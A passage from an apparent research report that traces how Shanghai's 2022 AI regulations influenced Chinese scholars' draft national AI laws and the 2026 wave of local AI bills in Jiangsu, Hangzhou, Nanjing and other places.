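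The authority would have 10 working days for a preliminary review of the application. It would have to decide within 45 days of accepting the application and could extend the deadline by 10 days (Art. 27). If the company later changed the program in a way that altered its risks, it would have to apply again (Art. 29). Working without a permit could bring a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue (Art. 63).

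If the program was not on the list, the company could launch it first and file its details within 10 working days (Art. 44). The regulator would then have 30 working days to issue a filing number (Art. 45).

Little of this system came from the Shanghai regulations. The Model Law puts products on the list according to their economic and social importance and the harm that could result if someone tampered with, destroyed or illegally obtained them. The Data Security Law of 2021 uses nearly the same test to classify data. The filing steps, including the deadlines of 10 and 30 working days, follow the Cyberspace Administration's provisions on recommendation algorithms.

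The idea of a negative list for AI may have come from Shanghai's regulations, since the scholars knew the text and Shenzhen's regulation has no such list. But China had also used a nationwide negative list for market access since 2018. The Model Law's list is best understood as a different instrument from Shanghai's, despite the shared name. Shanghai's list marks the limits of a general freedom to innovate, while the Model Law uses its list to set up a licensing regime and requires filing even for products that are not on it.

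The text cites the constitution and the 2017 plan but no local regulation, and its drafters are not known to have credited Shanghai. Beijing Normal University's account presents the negative list as part of a Chinese approach to balancing development and security. MLex reported that version 2.0 still combined a negative list with a record-keeping system.

### Critical AI in the 2024 Scholars' Draft

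A rival group of law professors, including Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law and Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, made a different choice in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars)*. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the draft to 16 March 2024, a month before version 2.0 of the Model Law. According to the entry, the draft's rules on compliance and supervision focus especially on "critical AI".

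Wang and colleagues contrast the Model Law, which they call centralised and precautionary, with the Scholars' Draft, which they call a flexible, tiered system that promotes innovation by managing different risks differently. CSET's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, introduces the Scholars' Draft mainly through its rules on liability and copyright. The draft would let developers use copyrighted material for training in most cases.

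Tiering by risk is too common to be evidence of Shanghai's influence. The term "critical AI" is closer to the "critical information infrastructure" of China's Cybersecurity Law than to anything in Shanghai's text. Both groups could have read Shanghai's regulation, but only the CASS group is known for building its system around a negative list, so the city's example evidently didn't lead scholars to agree on that approach.

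### Zhejiang University's theory of fit

Zhejiang University launched version 1.0 of its own expert draft on 24 September 2026. Red Star News reported in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) that the team spent nearly half a year on the draft and cut it from 174 articles to 99. Sun Xiaoxia, the law professor who presented its central theory, argues that risk comes from a mismatch between a system's abilities, the reliability of its judgement and the task people give it.

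The draft grades execution ability, cognitive maturity and task impact separately. Execution ability has four levels, from assistance to autonomous action. Cognitive maturity also has four, based on criteria such as accuracy, recognition of abnormal inputs, explainability and whether a human can take over. Task impact is low, general or high. There are 48 possible combinations, and an assessment has to consider the particular version, use and environment.

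The program that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-impact, because the draft presumes this for tasks that affect employment. The Shanghai regulations left that question open. The company would then have to show that the program was reliable enough for its task. If it was not, Sun's approach would let the company give it a simpler task rather than abandon it. A separate group of uses would be prohibited whatever their level of impact.

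Sun told Red Star News that looking up a system's fixed category isn't enough to decide whether it can safely do a particular task. This objection applies to both Shanghai's high-risk list and the Model Law's negative list. Sun's alternative is unfinished, and he acknowledged that the team still had to work out how to test cognitive maturity, how large a gap counts as a poor fit, and how assessments would connect with existing liability rules.

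Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) reports that the draft also responds to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on small firms. Reducing those burdens helps companies in a different way from Shanghai's leniency towards minor violations.

The draft's documented connection to local lawmaking is with Hangzhou. The team worked on it while doing research for two Hangzhou bills, and visited more than 20 local AI firms as well as large internet companies. One of the bills appears to be the AI industry regulation described in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (黄, 2026), which was open for comment in August 2026. Its proposals include graded safety assessments for open-source technology. If the national and local drafts share provisions, their dates alone won't show which came first, because the research for both went on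 at the same time.

### From a scholars' draft to an official bill

Scholars can't introduce a bill in the national legislature, so they have to persuade a body that can, such as the State Council or an NPC committee. China's Legislation Law lets official drafters invite experts to help with technical bills, or commission a university or research institute to write one. None of the three groups is known to have such a commission for an AI law.

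The scholars drafting these laws have contacts with government. Government advisers helped write version 2.0 of the Model Law, and the Zhejiang team discussed its draft with ministries. In *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues debated what an AI law should contain. The participants included a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry. Such contacts let scholars explain their proposals to officials, who can still reject them.

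Scholars' drafts can precede legislation by many years. Zhou Hanhua, also of CASS, led an expert draft of a personal information protection law that appeared in 2006, and the legislature passed a law on the subject fifteen years later, in 2021. By then officials had many other models, including the European Union's data protection regulation, so a provision found in both the draft and the law may not have come from the draft.

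The AI drafts also compete with each other. The editors of the 2024 symposium wrote that most scholars now favoured faster legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and specific rules. Scholars within CASS disagree too. Zhi told Legal Daily that the right time for a comprehensive law depends on how well lawmakers understand AI's development, its uses and existing regulation. Wang Hongyu, the legislative official who wanted a general law to cover only basic questions, would presumably not have wanted ten articles on permits.

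There is no official bill yet to compare with these drafts. The Interim Measures predate the Model Law, so it can't have influenced them. The scholars' use of Shanghai's wording is therefore good evidence that the regulation influenced academic drafting, but not that it influenced national law. If an official bill includes trading in computing resources or a list of unpunished AI violations, its drafters could have taken them from the Model Law or directly from Shanghai's regulation.

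## Later local AI rules in Shanghai and other places

Article 65 of the Shanghai Regulations left the detailed risk procedures to the city government.

### What Shanghai did next

It is still unclear whether Shanghai wrote the procedures. In July 2026, shortly before the city's annual World AI Conference, the Shanghai news site Kankan News published an article on the city's contribution to AI governance. The article credited the 2022 law with proposing (提出) a list for high-risk products and prior disclosure for the others, but named no product on the list and no office that keeps it. Xinhua reporters Wang Yongqian, Lu Wenjun and Cheng Siqi (2026) wrote in *九年之约，上海“日新日异”迈向“AI之城”* that the law had left "room for trial and error", but gave no example.

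Neither article mentions detailed procedures, a negative list, a list of unpunished violations or the expert committee on ethics. Both are celebratory and would leave out most administrative documents, so the omission doesn't show that the city failed to issue them. But nearly four years after the vote, the press was still describing the risk scheme from the text of the law and reporting no results.

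Follow-up to the promotional chapters is much easier to find. *Shanghai accelerates high-quality development of its artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a People's Daily article republished by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), describes plans after October 2022 to support new models, expand computing power and promote demonstration projects. The city was also developing a strategic advisory committee for AI, but its stated purpose was to give the industry expertise and talent, whereas Article 66 had called for an ethics committee.

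In 2024 Shanghai issued a larger plan called 模塑申城, roughly "models shape Shanghai". It covers computing clusters, training data and base models for particular industries. The city's science commission, 上海市科委, also lists two humanoid robot standards from that year. One grades embodied AI, meaning AI that controls a physical body, by its stage of development, whereas Article 65 required grading by risk.

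Shanghai has supervised generative AI mainly through the national system. By the end of 2024, 60 large models in the city had passed filing, according to the Shanghai science and technology commission (上海市科委). By 30 June 2026, Shanghai had registered 196 generative AI services, Wang and colleagues reported. Registration (登记) is a lighter procedure for services built on models that have already passed filing, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth. Both procedures grew out of the Interim Measures, not the filing system for tested models that the city was to explore under Article 16. A compliance centre at Mosu Space, a Shanghai incubator for large-model companies, advises firms on data security and algorithm filing.

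On 24 July 2026 the Communist Party's Shanghai committee adopted an opinion on making the city a centre of innovation in AI development and governance. Its resolution, published by the business outlet Yicai, calls for better evaluation systems, stronger safety supervision and legal safeguards for innovation. The resolution bases the city's AI policy on Xi Jinping's speeches and "unified national arrangements" (国家统一部署). It does not mention the 2022 law, risk tiers or sandboxes.

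### The drafts of 2026

Most of the local AI legislation that followed came almost four years after Shanghai's vote. In *AI立法地方探路* (October 2026), a survey for the state news magazine Outlook (瞭望), Zhang Shuning, Zhang Xuan and Li Xiaoling described a concentrated push by provinces, cities and special economic zones to legislate on AI. The table adds Chengdu's rule and Hangzhou's separate bill on robots, neither of which their survey covered.

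| Place | Text | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Suzhou | Local regulation | Passed 1 September 2026; in force 1 December |
| Chengdu | City government rule | In force 1 September 2026 |
| Jiangsu province | Draft regulation | First reading 29 July 2026; sent to the full provincial congress 2 December |
| Guangzhou | Draft regulation | Third reading and vote planned for October 2026 |
| Nanjing | Draft regulation | First reading in late June 2026 |
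| Xiamen | Draft special economic zone regulation | First reading 26 August 2026 |
| Wuxi | Draft regulation | At first-reading stage in October 2026 |
| Hangzhou | Draft regulation | Public comment until 27 August 2026 |
| Guangdong province | Draft regulation | Public comment in September 2026 |
| Hangzhou | Draft regulation on embodied robots | Reviewed by the city legislature 28 October 2025 |

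Jiangsu's provincial newspaper Xinhua Daily reported that Suzhou's legislature passed the city's AI rules on 1 September and that the province approved them on 30 September. The rules have 61 articles in seven chapters. The Outlook survey still listed them among the drafts awaiting a second reading.

Jiangsu's bill is further along than most. Yangtse Evening Post reported in August that the full provincial congress would vote on it in early 2027. In December, the news service Jiaohuidian reported that the standing committee had agreed to submit it. Guangzhou Daily reported that Guangzhou's vote was planned for October.

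Chengdu deliberately chose a government rule, which is weaker than a regulation passed by the legislature. A city official told Science and Technology Daily that a rule is easier to amend. The city intends to test the rule in practice and can propose turning it into a local regulation after two years. Chengdu evidently thought it still needed its own trial despite the Shanghai Regulations.

Local governments also issue policy papers, which set targets and offer subsidies but, unlike regulations, are not passed by local legislatures. Hangzhou's draft AI plan for 2025, the *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案*, aimed for two world-class foundation models and more than 25 influential models for particular industries. Twenty proposed measures for Beijing's sub-centre in Tongzhou district include vouchers for computing power, data and models. Any resemblance between such papers and the Shanghai regulations would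 be evidence about industrial policy, not about how legislatures regulate AI.

### Four Shanghai features in three drafts

The table compares Hangzhou's AI bill, Nanjing's AI bill and Hangzhou's robot bill with the Shanghai Regulations on four governance features. "Not reported" means that press coverage doesn't mention the feature, though the draft may still contain it.

| Shanghai feature | Hangzhou AI bill (2026) | Nanjing AI bill (2026) | Hangzhou robot bill (2025) |
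|---|---|---|---|
| List for high-risk products | Room left for a risk list | Not reported | Not reported |
| Prior disclosure for the rest | Reported for the 2026 drafts as a group | Reported for the 2026 drafts as a group | Not reported |
| Sandbox | Limited pilots | Limited pilots | Sandbox by name |
| List of unpunished minor violations | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The first two rows rely mainly on the Outlook survey, whose reporters wrote that the new drafts continue (沿用) the model of the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws. Their summary combines Shenzhen's formula for high-risk AI, "prior assessment and risk warning", with Shanghai's formula for the rest, "prior disclosure and later control" (事前披露+事后控制).

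The reporters' summary is the most direct evidence that Shanghai's risk scheme influenced other local laws. Its main weakness is that it paraphrases the drafts without saying which ones use which words. A Hangzhou draft could use Shenzhen's "tracking" (跟踪) instead of "control" and still fit the description. The reporters also say the new drafts set a clearer standard than either 2022 law, with tiers that depend mainly on the risk of the particular application.

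Dong Yulan, head of the AI division at Hangzhou's planning commission, told the Outlook reporters that supervision should depend on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and a prior risk assessment. He said this would leave room to refine a risk list and regulatory standards later. Shanghai had also deferred the details of its high-risk list.

The Nanjing and Hangzhou drafts both allow limited trials of innovative technologies whose risks are uncertain. The Outlook reporters presented this as turning local sandbox practice into law. Hangzhou's robot bill would explicitly explore a sandbox, along with tiered supervision, according to the news site Huanqiu. That bill was already open for comment in August 2025, so Hangzhou's interest in sandboxes predates the 2026 drafts. Sandboxes were also familiar from Europe, so their use in these drafts is little evidence of Shanghai's influence.

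The coverage describes nothing in the drafts like Shanghai's list of unpunished minor violations, the governance clause that the CASS scholars had taken up in their Model Law. The drafts do contain other forms of leniency. Nanjing, Xiamen and Hangzhou would tolerate some investment losses by government-backed funds, and Hangzhou would also create a liability exemption for open-source data.

Hangzhou differs most clearly from Shanghai in its chapter on open source. Huang (黄) reported that the chapter covers developer communities, the evaluation of open-source talent, foundations, licences and compliance certification. Hangzhou's draft was the first in the country to give open source its own chapter. Dong told the Outlook reporters that open source still lacked clear legal rules and that the city was building on its existing strength in the field. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, two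 of China's best-known publishers of open models.

Nanjing Daily reported that Tang Weihua, a Nanjing legislator and company executive, wanted a city ethics committee to review major public projects before they went ahead, a stronger role than that of Shanghai's expert committee. Most suggestions made it into the Nanjing draft, but the newspaper didn't say whether Tang's was among them.

Shenzhen may have had more experience to offer these drafters than Shanghai did. An official of its legislature told the Outlook reporters that lawmakers had inspected how the city was implementing its AI regulation. They found that the city sometimes put more effort into announcing uses for AI than into getting them adopted, and the government included their recommendations in later policies. The reporters describe no comparable inspection in Shanghai.

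### Jiangsu's borrowed definition

Jiangsu province, which borders Shanghai, provides much better evidence of direct borrowing. In *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (July 2026), Chen Yuefei reported for Xinhua Daily that the province's draft defined the AI industry by drawing on the experience of "Shanghai, Shenzhen and other places" (借鉴上海、深圳等地经验). The province had to write its own definition because national law had none. The claim is in the newspaper's words rather than a drafter's, but it identifies both the provision and the cities.

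The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress text defines the AI industry through the software and hardware products, system applications and integrated services involved in AI research and use. The main part of Jiangsu's definition, as Chen gave it, lists the same items in the same order. The Chinese wording of that part differs only by two missing instances of 和 ("and").

Jiangsu's provision on data also calls for datasets to serve the same four uses, in the same order, as Shanghai's Article 17 and the CASS scholars' Model Law, so Jiangsu could have taken the list from either. But Jiangsu also guarantees small firms affordable public computing power, as Shanghai's law does but the Model Law does not. Affordable computing had become a common policy goal by 2026, and Guangzhou's draft promises it too. Even so, the acknowledgement and the matching text together make it likely that Jiangsu drew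 directly on the Shanghai Regulations.

Jiangsu borrowed a definition and probably some promotional wording from Shanghai, but its rule on explaining algorithms is closer to Shenzhen's compulsory one. According to the Outlook survey, AI providers in fields such as public administration, health care, finance and justice would have to explain decisions that may affect personal rights or the public interest when a person entitled to an explanation asks for one. The survey doesn't list hiring, so it is unclear whether Jiangsu's rule would help an applicant rejected by a program that ranks recorded interviews.

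### Stock phrases and national policy

Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying when it concerns routine duties. Hangzhou's robot bill requires district governments to follow the city's "overall requirements and arrangements" (总体要求和部署) and do the work related to developing the industry. Article 5 of Shanghai's regulations is almost the same. Hangzhou may have copied the sentence, but it would fit a law promoting nearly any industry.

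Suzhou's regulation and Hangzhou's robot bill both include among their principles development driven by application scenarios, coordination across the industry, and safety and control (场景牵引、生态协同、安全可控), in that order. None of these is among the principles in Article 4 of the Shanghai regulations, but the second and third also appear in the Shanghai Party committee's 2026 resolution. All three later texts seem to draw on the policy language of the mid-2020s, which had changed since Shanghai's law.

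National policy also accounts for much of the governance content, which drafters could have written without the Shanghai law. Wen Yuheng, a specialist in AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook that legislation in 2022, before large language models came to public attention, had focused on building the industry. National agencies had since issued rules on generative AI and ethics review. The new drafts combine these requirements with algorithm filing, model safety assessments and content labels. The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts, for example, would require generative AI providers to prevent illegal output and have procedures for reviewing content and handling emergencies.

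Local officials also cite the central government when explaining why they are legislating. Zheng Xuwei, an official of Xiamen's legislature, told Xiamen Daily that the city was carrying out central decisions and using its freedom as a special economic zone to experiment. The drafting note for Hangzhou's robot bill cites Xi's statements, the national government work report and central plans for robotics as reasons for the legislation. The drafting note for the Beijing sub-centre's measures begins with the State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI+", a programme to spread AI across the economy. The timing of the new drafts also fits that programme better than it fits Shanghai's 2022 law.

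Officials in Nanjing emphasised local experience. The Yangtse Evening Post described the city's 62-article draft as a way to turn its existing industrial policies into law. The draft would share some features with Shanghai's regulations even if Nanjing had not copied them, since both cities support the industry with data, computing power and public contracts.

### Competition between cities

Cities also legislate to attract AI companies. Yicai reported that Hangzhou had drafted its AI bill as part of a campaign to become China's "first city" for AI innovation and development. In its 2025 plan, the city had already aimed to seize the "commanding heights" of AI and raise more than 100 billion yuan in investment funds. Shanghai, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou and Wuxi are all in the Yangtze Delta, so a company can move between them without leaving the region.

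The competition shows in rival claims to be first. Huang reported in August that Hangzhou's draft was the first to propose a support system for one-person companies, businesses in which a single founder uses AI to do the work of a team. But Nanjing's legislature had already discussed a draft with such a system in June. In November, Xinhua Daily called Suzhou's law the first local regulation in the country to support these companies. That claim is reasonable because Suzhou's law had passed, while the other two texts were still drafts when the press described them.

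Competition between cities is compatible with borrowing from Shanghai, because it gives cities a reason to copy useful incentives from their neighbours and then add something of their own, such as Hangzhou's open-source chapter. It explains why a city would want a similar law, but not why Jiangsu's definition matches Shanghai's so closely. That definition was most likely copied from the Shanghai text or from a document that shared its wording.
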